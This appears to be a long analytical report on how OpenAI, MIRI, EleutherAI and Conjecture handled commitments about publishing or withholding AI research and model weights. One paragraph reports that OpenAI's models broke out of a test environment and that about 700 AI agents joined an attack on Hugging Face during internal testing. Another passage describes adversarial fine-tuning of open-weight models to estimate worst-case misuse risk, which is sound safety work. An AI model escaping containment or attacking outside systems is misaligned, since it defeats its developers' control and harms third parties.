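All of this assumes that releasing models does not speed up the development of the next ones, and critics think it does. Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) said that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting". Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. If the money and rivalry that releases bring doubled the pace of progress, people would face smaller steps but have half as long to adapt to the same total change.

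Before it launched GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might accelerate the AI race. According to the GPT-4 system card, they predicted that delaying the launch by another six months and publicizing the model more quietly would each reduce the acceleration. OpenAI had already spent about six months on safety work, and it launched the model without the additional six-month delay.

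ChatGPT's release seems to have changed Google's behavior, since Google had been cautious about releasing its own chatbots until ChatGPT became popular. A defender of the release can argue that rivals would have made the same progress in private and that holding back would only have made the eventual jump larger, which may be partly true.

Public release also can't reveal dangers that arise before a model is public. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. About 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. This happened during internal testing, so releasing models more gradually would not have prevented it.

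Iterative deployment is a good argument against years of secret work followed by a sudden launch, but it gives a company little help in deciding whether to launch a particular model this month. Altman writes that society needs time without saying how much, and the approach sets no minimum time between releases and specifies no finding that would stop the next one.

### Open weights again in 2025

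In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2, almost six years earlier.

Competition also helped persuade OpenAI to publish weights in 2025, though in 2023 it had helped persuade the company to keep GPT-4's design secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to OpenAI's best model at the time on many reasoning tests. Developers who could download a strong model for free had less reason to build on OpenAI's. Days after R1's release, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy.

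OpenAI prepared more thoroughly for the release of gpt-oss than it had for GPT-2's. In July it postponed the launch to run more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that it could not take the weights back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then trained gpt-oss further, as a well-funded attacker might, to make it as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. Even then it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It added at most slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open models.

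This is a much better test than watching forums for signs of misuse, because it estimates the harm before the decision becomes irreversible. Someone might still find a better way to train the model later, and OpenAI employees ran the tests, but it gave OpenAI a good reason to think the release was safe.

The release also cost OpenAI little. It launched GPT-5, a stronger model, two days later and kept that model's weights private.

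### The restructuring and the lost words

The capped-profit company lasted until October 2025. Investors had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024, and Ebrahim explains that this money would have become debt unless OpenAI adopted a more conventional structure without profit caps. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that after the change the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%.

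The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still appoints all of the company's directors, so Ebrahim confused control with ownership when writing that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. But the Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company's growth. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the nonprofit's stake will be worth more the more OpenAI succeeds as a company. Conversely, if holding back a model lowers the company's value by $1 billion, the Foundation loses about $260 million.

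OpenAI also changed its official mission. Willison (2026) collected the mission statements from its tax filings for 2016 to 2024. The American tax authority can use these statements to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose. In the 2016 filing, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped that sentence from the filing for 2018, the year of the Charter. OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022, and in 2024 it cut everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

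Most of the press attention went to the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. The word was only two years old, and older filings had the phrase "safe AI technology". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, incorrectly reported that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. Ebrahim saw its removal as an explicit sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety.

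The wording is weaker evidence than that, because the filing for 2024 used nearly the same words as the mission statement in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Ebrahim argues more convincingly that a mission with no mention of safety will make it harder to hold the boards accountable. The deletion of the sentence about open sharing matters more for publication, and it happened before OpenAI had a company, an investor or a product.

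### The Charter and "Our principles"

The Charter matters more now that the word "safe" is gone from OpenAI's mission, because OpenAI still promises in the Charter to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". The attorneys general of Delaware and California gave the Charter some legal standing when they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter as a description of those principles.

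OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before changing its formal mission, but the notice requirement does not mention the Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at an address on OpenAI's website. It is unclear whether that means the October 2025 text or whatever version OpenAI later posts there.

In April 2026 OpenAI published "Our principles", in which Altman listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits both the forecast about publishing and the pledge to stop competing. In place of the pledge, it forecasts periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. It does not specify what would trigger such a period or mention stepping aside.

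The argument about power has also changed. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman now wants to counter that concentration by putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". If withholding a model keeps power in a few hands, then withholding it, rather than releasing it, needs special justification. Altman does write that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its limits as evidence comes in.

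Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the pledge to step aside for a safer project intact. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, therefore went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer do so. But in its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, and linked to the new text. OpenAI has thus given regulators and the public different accounts of which principles it follows.

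Altman promised in the new text that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He explained one change by calling the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but he did not mention the missing pledge. That omission broke the promise if the new principles have replaced the Charter, but if the Charter still applies, OpenAI had no change to explain.

### How the clauses fared

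| Statement | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will not keep information private for private benefit (early mission text) | Promise | Lapsed without announcement |
| Safety and security concerns will reduce publishing (Charter) | Forecast | Kept for a different reason |
| OpenAI will provide public goods and spread safety research (Charter) | Promise | Kept, but loosely worded |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI (Charter) | Promise | None yet |

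The Charter did not repeat OpenAI's earlier promise not to withhold information for private benefit, but OpenAI never announced that the promise had ended. The promise is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4 report. OpenAI's investors profit when competitors can't copy GPT-4, even if, as OpenAI might say, its commercial success also benefits the public by paying for its mission.

The label in the second row describes OpenAI's secrecy, not its forecast. OpenAI publishes less about how it builds its best models, as it predicted, but its chief scientist said the main reason in 2023 was competition.

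OpenAI has a better record on sharing safety and policy work. It publishes its rules for how its models should behave and revised them in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research groups would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company, under agreed terms for publishing their findings.

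OpenAI also publishes what its models discover. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented new results in mathematics, computer science and physics and asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. These results are public goods, but they reveal little about how to build a competing model.

The pledge to stop competing is harder to judge. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman recently said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, other leading laboratories probably have a better-than-even chance of building one within two years, which is the Charter's example of a condition that would trigger the pledge. OpenAI could still say it will get there first, or that no rival is safety-conscious enough, but it has published no assessment of either point. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points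 out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so the directors who would have to decide have divided duties.

OpenAI's attitude to rivalry has changed, though it still worries about a race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI wrote that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same post proposed shared limits on superintelligence, so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. OpenAI also wrote in the post that pausing some of its own work in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

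In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing unilaterally if a safer rival was ahead, but it now asks all laboratories to accept limits together. A shared limit could achieve more, because one company stepping aside does not stop the others. But OpenAI has not proposed where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Until laboratories agree on such a limit, the Charter pledge is more definite than the proposal. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the pledge, and to describe how it would carry it out.

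## MIRI's policy of not disclosing research by default

In November 2018, seven months after OpenAI forecast in its Charter that it would publish less, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a much smaller nonprofit in Berkeley, California, decided to keep most of its research secret. MIRI works on the dangers of AI that is more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to create such AI as quickly as possible. He later rejected his assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. By about 2003, MIRI had turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

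MIRI has no investors and no AI product to sell. The commercial motives that make OpenAI's secrecy hard to interpret are therefore absent.

### The rule and its reasons

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He wrote that most of MIRI's future results "will remain internal-only" unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a specific safety benefit.

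Soares wrote "will", so this was a commitment, but a loose one. It covered "most" results, MIRI chose the exceptions, and Soares set no date or test for ending it. The closest he came to a condition was writing that he was not keen to press MIRI's ideas on anyone until they were much simpler and clearer, or until there was a project that was committed to the common good, careful about security and interested in this kind of research.

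The secrecy mainly covered a research program that MIRI had begun in 2017. Most AI developers use gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights little by little to improve its output. The resulting model is very hard to understand. MIRI instead wanted a foundation for powerful AI that people could understand from the start. It saw this as part of "deconfusion", its term for becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

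MIRI adopted the rule partly to speed up its research. Soares thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe and might arrive soon, and that writing papers and defending half-formed intuitions took time away from research. He also thought people concentrate better when nobody outside will see their work, as start-up founders often report, though he considered this a minor benefit.

Soares doubted that outsiders would lose much from the policy, since machine-learning researchers weren't using the theories MIRI had already published. He thought MIRI's ideas were still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notes, which recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism over hundreds of pages. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations.

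His remaining reasons came from the fear of helping people build more capable AI. Researchers who worried about this tended to avoid a promising idea until they had thought through its possible uses, which took a lot of effort. MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a slow approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely there and having wider-ranging discussions.

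The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own reports, including Soares's, and something other than secrecy may explain them. Two years later, MIRI (2020) described similar benefits from small retreats in general and from living together in quiet rural areas during the pandemic, without attributing them to secrecy.

To work faster and stay focused, a laboratory could withhold even results it considered harmless, so outsiders couldn't infer from MIRI's silence that it had found anything dangerous.

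### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why MIRI might or might not want to share a discovery. A computer rounds numbers as it calculates, and the errors can build up. In interval arithmetic, a program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single value. If the square root of 2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42 and that of 3 between 1.73 and 1.74, their sum must lie between 3.14 and 3.16. This doesn't make calculations faster, but it guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

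Nobody can sort photographs of cats with probability theory alone, and an engineer can build a program that sorts them without thinking much about the theory. But researchers relied on probability theory to develop machine learning, and they still use it to understand their methods. Similarly, if MIRI worked out what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, other people might use the same concepts to build more powerful systems, whether or not they aimed them well.

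Soares did not claim to know which kind of discovery MIRI would make. He argued that because it is very hard to predict where an insight will lead, MIRI should delay releasing its results, possibly for a very long time. This is a reasonable argument for delay, but it has no clear limit. Almost any deep idea about intelligence might help someone build a more capable system, and a group that treats each one as dangerous until proven harmless will publish very little.

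Soares acknowledged that secrecy would matter less if existing methods were close to producing AGI, because a small group working on something else would have little effect on how soon it arrived. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Since then, developers have made rapid progress with neural networks trained by gradient descent, the approach MIRI was trying to replace. MIRI's secrecy therefore probably prevented little harm, though Soares could not have known that in 2018.

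### What MIRI published anyway

Soares did not name a person or committee to decide what MIRI would release, and in practice much depended on the researcher. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, wanted to collaborate with other laboratories, so he and MIRI agreed that his work would stay public by default. In 2020 he published a long comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI.

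MIRI considered two other projects its most interesting public work of that year. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe an agent, meaning anything that makes choices. The usual models start with an agent and a separate environment, joined by a fixed channel for information and actions. Garrabrant let the boundary between the two depend on how an observer divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism", a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one is considering.

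MIRI warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole, most of which it still kept internal.

Some results stayed unpublished for reasons unrelated to danger. Soares mentioned in 2018 that he had solved the original version of an open problem about "tiling agents", which asks when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve its important properties. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he was spending little time on papers. Secrecy by default makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a result is unpublished because it is dangerous or because nobody has written it up.

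### Secrecy among colleagues

Jack Clark of OpenAI told Axios that MIRI's nondisclosure policy was useful, if only because the AI community would learn from the consequences. Much of what outsiders have learned about them comes from former staff.

Soares expected the rule to make it easier to share ideas inside MIRI, because researchers could tell one another about an idea immediately and consider its dangers only when somebody wanted to publish it. Two former researchers said the rule's effect on internal sharing was closer to the opposite.

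Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes working at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced the policy. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected group that taught reasoning techniques.) In 2017, as MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, many researchers were working on secret projects. Taylor and others were told not to even ask what their colleagues were doing, in case answering revealed that a secret project existed. An executive would put people with similar projects in touch. She also met opposition to a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question openly would make it arrive sooner.

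Military and intelligence organizations have good reason to restrict information internally, because each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, as does each extra group that holds a dangerous result. Such restrictions do more harm in a small research group, where progress may depend on combining different people's ideas. MIRI's researchers were also among the people most likely to take the danger seriously.

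Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. His examples concerned a plan for using advanced AI and some of Yudkowsky's tweets, not the secrecy.

Jessica Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017. She linked it partly to an environment that had encouraged her to think something as simple as a blog post could destroy the world. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed a different social circle she had belonged to, and she responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Their disagreement about the cause of her illness does not affect her account of the rules.

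Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares advised. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he told his interviewers, Bird Concept and Raemon (both online names), that the team had an "info bubble". Members could share their own ideas at their discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. The whole purpose of the project was to absorb his way of thinking, so they could rarely tell his ideas from their own. They were reluctant to share anything because they would first have needed a long discussion of which ideas had come from whom.

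Soares also kept most of his specific theories from the team because they were close to ideas for more capable AI. The fear was that his way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI, where it would speed up progress. Kwa thought the team had too little evidence for this fear and had been "overly cautious".

One member of the team later roughly estimated a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful. If it was, the chance that it would spread was perhaps 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people without publishing. The combined risk was therefore about 2% with care and 7.5% without. Talking freely would have more than tripled a small risk, and the inexperienced team had only a small chance of a breakthrough to offset it. But outsiders could also have told the team sooner if its work was unproductive.

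When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had previously worked at MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Kwa suggested that a group like this should work openly until it starts producing impressive results and only then become secretive. The team would then have received criticism early, when it most needed it, though this approach would not work if a single early idea were dangerous.

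Kwa's colleagues did not all agree with him. Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he thought communication problems with Soares had roughly halved the team's speed. Peter Barnett's view was between Kwa's and Gillen's. Soares replied that he had only reluctantly agreed to give the team some of his time, and he thought this reluctance explained much of what went wrong. They were all describing one small project, so their accounts are better evidence of how the rule worked than of its effect on MIRI as a whole.

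### Whether secrecy cost MIRI support

In his 2018 announcement, Soares predicted that the policy would make it harder for donors to judge MIRI's work and for MIRI to raise money. He also expected trouble recruiting and evaluating researchers, less advice from outsiders, and awkwardness in keeping secrets. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks. By 2018 it had more money and thought its time was better spent on research than on persuading others.

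Some outsiders objected to the policy. In 2019 a reviewer of AI safety charities argued that donors should not support a group merely because it says it is doing good. A group that withholds its research might have made dangerous discoveries, but it might equally have nothing worth publishing, or enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets. One of MIRI's supporters replied that few outsiders had checked its work even when it was public, and that the better test was whether its leaders reasoned well. That test may be sensible for someone who knows the leaders, but a stranger has little evidence for judging how well they reason.

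MIRI nevertheless raised about $6.4 million in 2020. More than two-thirds of it, $4.38 million, came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and others gave about $1.1 million. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it already had strong support and partly because it had no settled plans to present to donors. MIRI (2025) wrote that gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraisers unnecessary for six years. At the end of 2024, MIRI still had just over two years' worth of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

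The policy clearly did not leave MIRI short of money, though MIRI might have raised more without it. MIRI was also relying partly on the reputation it had earned when it published more. Open Philanthropy had made an earlier grant partly because it liked MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Funders might never have seen a result like that under the new policy.

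MIRI was campaigning in public by the time it held its next fundraiser, in December 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. This was its largest fundraiser ever, though it had aimed for $6 million. Early in 2026 it received another $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor.

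MIRI's new openness may have helped the fundraiser, as may its leaders' bestselling book and growing public concern about AI. Of the roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they provided 62% of the donations. Years of secrecy had not driven these donors away, but the figures don't show how many others it did drive away.

### The failure of the research and the turn to policy

MIRI reported in December 2019 that it was making steady progress on its new program but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, MIRI announced that Soares had concluded the work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was not sure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought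 AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different research.

Soares had expected secrecy to speed up the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed it significantly, although he still believed people should do some dangerous work in secret. Conjecture, an AI company that later wrote its own secrecy policy, also acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity.

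The 2017 program might well have failed even without secrecy, since it was a very ambitious attempt to replace the foundations of modern AI. Kwa's experience suggests that secrecy can make people slower to recognize that a project is failing, but there is no good evidence that it caused this one to fail.

Other researchers also could not learn from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* called MIRI's secrecy understandable but complained that, in some areas of research, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or why it had not worked. Other people may therefore repeat its mistakes. MIRI could reply that a failed method of making AI safe may still contain ideas for making it more capable. That is plausible for this project, which sought methods as widely applicable as gradient descent, but much less so for a general account of what went wrong.

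In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and after the release of ChatGPT they found the public and politicians more receptive than they had expected. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, where Demski worked, in 2024. Later that year, Roko (2024) asked on a forum what MIRI was doing, and a member of its communications staff replied that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". By December 2025 MIRI was supporting only a small amount of this research. Its most visible work was now public and consisted of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a draft international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence.

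There is no known announcement ending the 2018 rule. Kwa's team was still following strict secrecy rules in 2023. In late 2025 a MIRI employee said MIRI had adopted the rule years earlier, but did not say whether it still applied.

The outcome is *kept*. MIRI has not released the main body of the research it withheld, and it has not replaced fear of aiding capabilities as its reason for withholding it. The rule was meant for technical research that might help people build more powerful AI. MIRI now publishes much of what it produces, but a draft treaty or a popular book doesn't carry that risk, so publishing such work doesn't mean the rule has lapsed.

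MIRI reduced its secret research because that research had failed and because its leaders thought they could do more good by persuading governments. Commercial pressure can't explain the change. MIRI had no investors expecting a return, and no rival's product put it at a disadvantage for keeping research secret. If anything, its need for donations was a reason to publish more.

MIRI's restraint was also fairly easy to maintain, because there is little temptation to publish a failed project. Success would have been harder to handle, since MIRI would have had to decide whom to trust with a discovery that might make AI both safer and more powerful. Demski recalled that people at MIRI generally believed "something would happen" if they found something good enough, but it was never clear to him what.

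## EleutherAI and Conjecture: open release, then a written secrecy policy

Connor Leahy took three positions on publication in about three years. In 2019 he withheld a copy of GPT-2 that he had planned to release. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away. By 2022 he was running Conjecture, a company with detailed written rules for keeping its discoveries secret.

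### The copy of GPT-2

In June 2019 Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with this kind of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he announced that he had trained a full-size copy of GPT-2. It had taken about 200 hours of his time and €600 to €800 in cloud services, and Google had provided the main computing power for free. He said he would publish the weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

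Leahy thought OpenAI had been wrong to withhold its own model, and argued in a long essay that releasing it might help people learn to deal with misinformation online. He also asked readers to change his mind. Jack Clark and two colleagues from OpenAI talked to him for an hour but didn't persuade him. Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, did, and six days after the essay Leahy announced that he would not release his own model.

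Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he now argued that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. If people who delay a release expect to be ridiculed or to lose out to a rival, he reasoned, everyone will hurry. He deferred to OpenAI over a model he considered fairly harmless to help establish that habit. This is close to the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues recommend for the unilateralist's curse.

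The copy then turned out to be poor. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) compared it with the original on three standard tests of predicting text. On one of them, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy scored 109.47. A score of 109 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between 109 equally likely words. Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2.

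This nearly persuaded him to release the copy after all. He decided against it because someone might save computing time by using the copy as a starting point for a better model, and because a release would undercut his argument about cooperation. He acknowledged that the decision was mostly symbolic.

He withheld only the weights of the largest model. His code, his instructions for rebuilding the dataset, and a smaller model all stayed online. That smaller model was slightly bigger than the largest one OpenAI had released by then. In August the two Brown students published a much better copy, which Gokaslan and colleagues justified partly on the grounds that many other people could do the same.

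Leahy's public deadline probably did more to change his mind than being taken seriously by important people, which was the reason some readers suspected. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy about a private plan. Being taken seriously may have helped, but if it had been the main reason, the hour with OpenAI should have been enough to persuade him.

The outcome is *kept*, because Leahy held the model back while OpenAI was withholding its own. After OpenAI made the original available for anyone to download in November 2019, there was no longer a reason to withhold an inferior copy.

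### EleutherAI's argument for release

Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI was withholding. The volunteers published a large collection of training text called the Pile, then a series of models. The biggest, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. According to EleutherAI, the model was for a time the world's largest open-source language model.

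Many people raised safety concerns about the project, and InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy answered them with a post on EleutherAI's blog. The post, *Why Release a Large Language Model*, called AI safety possibly the most important problem anyone could work on and gave three reasons for releasing a model like GPT-3 anyway.

The first was that some safety research requires the weights. Researchers need them to study what happens inside a model, and some abilities appear only in large models. EleutherAI thought that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be just a much larger version of existing language models, so it wanted people to study these models before they became dangerous. Because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world.

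EleutherAI's second reason was that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. Any well-funded group could then make one, and several had. EleutherAI also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. If those actors could build or buy the technology anyway, keeping it from everyone else would prevent less than 1% of the harm.

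Finally, the group argued that secrecy did nothing to make society less vulnerable to false information. It compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned for making it easier to fake pictures. Leahy similarly told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released a model, and that the group could do the most good by giving academics access.

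The first reason is the strongest of the three. EleutherAI now counts more than 200 papers from its research. Its later Pythia models, published with copies saved at intermediate stages, let outsiders study how a model changes during training. But many of the papers are not about safety, so the total is only rough evidence that release did more good than harm.

The second reason depends on invented percentages. It is plausible for weapons or state propaganda, where a few capable groups matter most, but less so for spam and fraud, because unskilled people can do much of the harm and published weights help them most. The absence of a catastrophe from GPT-3 also isn't evidence about ordinary crime.

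EleutherAI had a better case that it would not speed up the leading laboratories, which already had models at least as good. According to one later estimate, if OpenAI had published its code for training GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner, but Meta would have finished its own large model only about two weeks sooner. Open code and weights therefore probably help small groups most, including academic safety researchers but also start-ups and other developers. EleutherAI's members, for example, contributed to the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had little to do with safety.

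EleutherAI did say that it would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI has never had such a model, so the promise has not been tested. A commitment about a model ten times the size of GPT-3 would have been more useful. There is no known list of results or models that the group's members withheld.

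In 2021, EleutherAI called it futile to try to keep the technology from bad actors. It became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023 and still favors open models, but it now also works on safeguards that survive when users download a model's weights and retrain it.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Leahy started Conjecture, a for-profit alignment research company, in London with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. Venture capitalists invested $10 million, but the founders kept control of the board. They founded Conjecture instead of just getting EleutherAI more computing power partly because they thought alignment needed organizations that could coordinate their work and control who knew what.

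Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered information that might help anyone build AGI sooner, most obviously new code or techniques for training models faster. It also covered Conjecture's interest in techniques others had already published, since revealing that interest might draw attention to them. It did not cover information that was only embarrassing.

Under Conjecture's policy, every project had one of three disclosure levels. Only people on a written list could know about a "secret" project. A "private" project could be shared with named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organization, and a "public" one with anyone. Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", had access to everything.

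Conjecture used a calculation to explain why it kept secrets from its own staff. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If only five people know, the chance rises to 77%.

It was much easier to make a project secret than to make it public:

| Change | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| Start a new project as secret | Anyone could ask, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse |
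| Secret to private | Every member of the project, and Leahy |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | Leahy, and usually the project's leader |
| Public to private | Nobody specified, because staff were to avoid this change |

These rules reverse the unilateralist's curse, because the most cautious member of a project could stop publication. If a project has ten members and each is 90% likely to favor release, the chance that all ten favor it is about 35%, even before anyone asks the outsiders.

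The policy allowed some exceptions. Members of a secret project could agree in writing that particular facts were safe to share more widely, and those facts then counted as private. Staff could also discuss an idea that would help alignment if they saw only a very small chance that it would advance capabilities. But they could not skip the process just because time was short, so an employee who, at an event, met someone with a closely related idea had to let the opportunity pass.

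Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including senior managers, but promised to be lenient about mistakes. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or Alfour would if Leahy was the suspect.

The company gave three reasons for publishing the policy. It wanted other people to hold it to account, writing "shame on us if we break this principle". It hoped that organizations with similar rules would find it easier to trust each other with secrets, and it wanted suggestions for improving the policy. The second and third reasons are convincing, but publication did less for accountability, because outsiders could not see whether anyone followed the rules.

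When Conjecture posted its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on a discussion forum, readers found several problems. One warned that consensus decisions and outside consultation would be slow, and that Leahy would struggle to think through the company's strategy if nobody else knew all its secrets. Another noticed that restrictions on a secret became harder to relax as more people learned it. A third complained that the document explained how to handle dangerous information but hardly how to recognize it. That last criticism seems right, because the policy gave only five examples and a general instruction to be cautious, and otherwise left the question to project leaders and Leahy.

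### What became of the policy

By December 2024 the company's website carried a revised version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), which was still dated July 2022 and kept most of the rules. The original named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of outsiders Conjecture was considering as reviewers. The revision still required outside approval but named nobody, and it is unclear whether Conjecture ever appointed anyone.

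Meanwhile, Leahy became a prominent campaigner. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and later worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

Conjecture is not known to have announced an end to the policy, or to have relaxed it to please a customer or investor. Neither its business nor its campaigning gave it much reason to end or relax the policy. A company that sells AI products already has reason to keep a faster training method to itself, and a campaigner can argue for a ban without revealing such a method.

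The outcome is classified as *kept*, but the evidence is thin. An outsider could not distinguish a company that kept its secrets well from one that had abandoned its secrecy policy but had nothing to hide.

### Restraint that depends on one person

Leahy's decisions are easier to reconcile than they first appear. In 2021 EleutherAI argued that the real damage came from showing how to build GPT-3, and in 2022 Conjecture tried to keep such knowledge from spreading. Someone could publish the weights of a familiar model and keep a new training method secret without contradiction.

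But EleutherAI had published methods too. InfoQ reported that its 2021 model GPT-J trained 125% more efficiently than an earlier EleutherAI model, partly because of new software that the group also released. A year later, Conjecture's rules treated code that trained networks faster as an infohazard by default.

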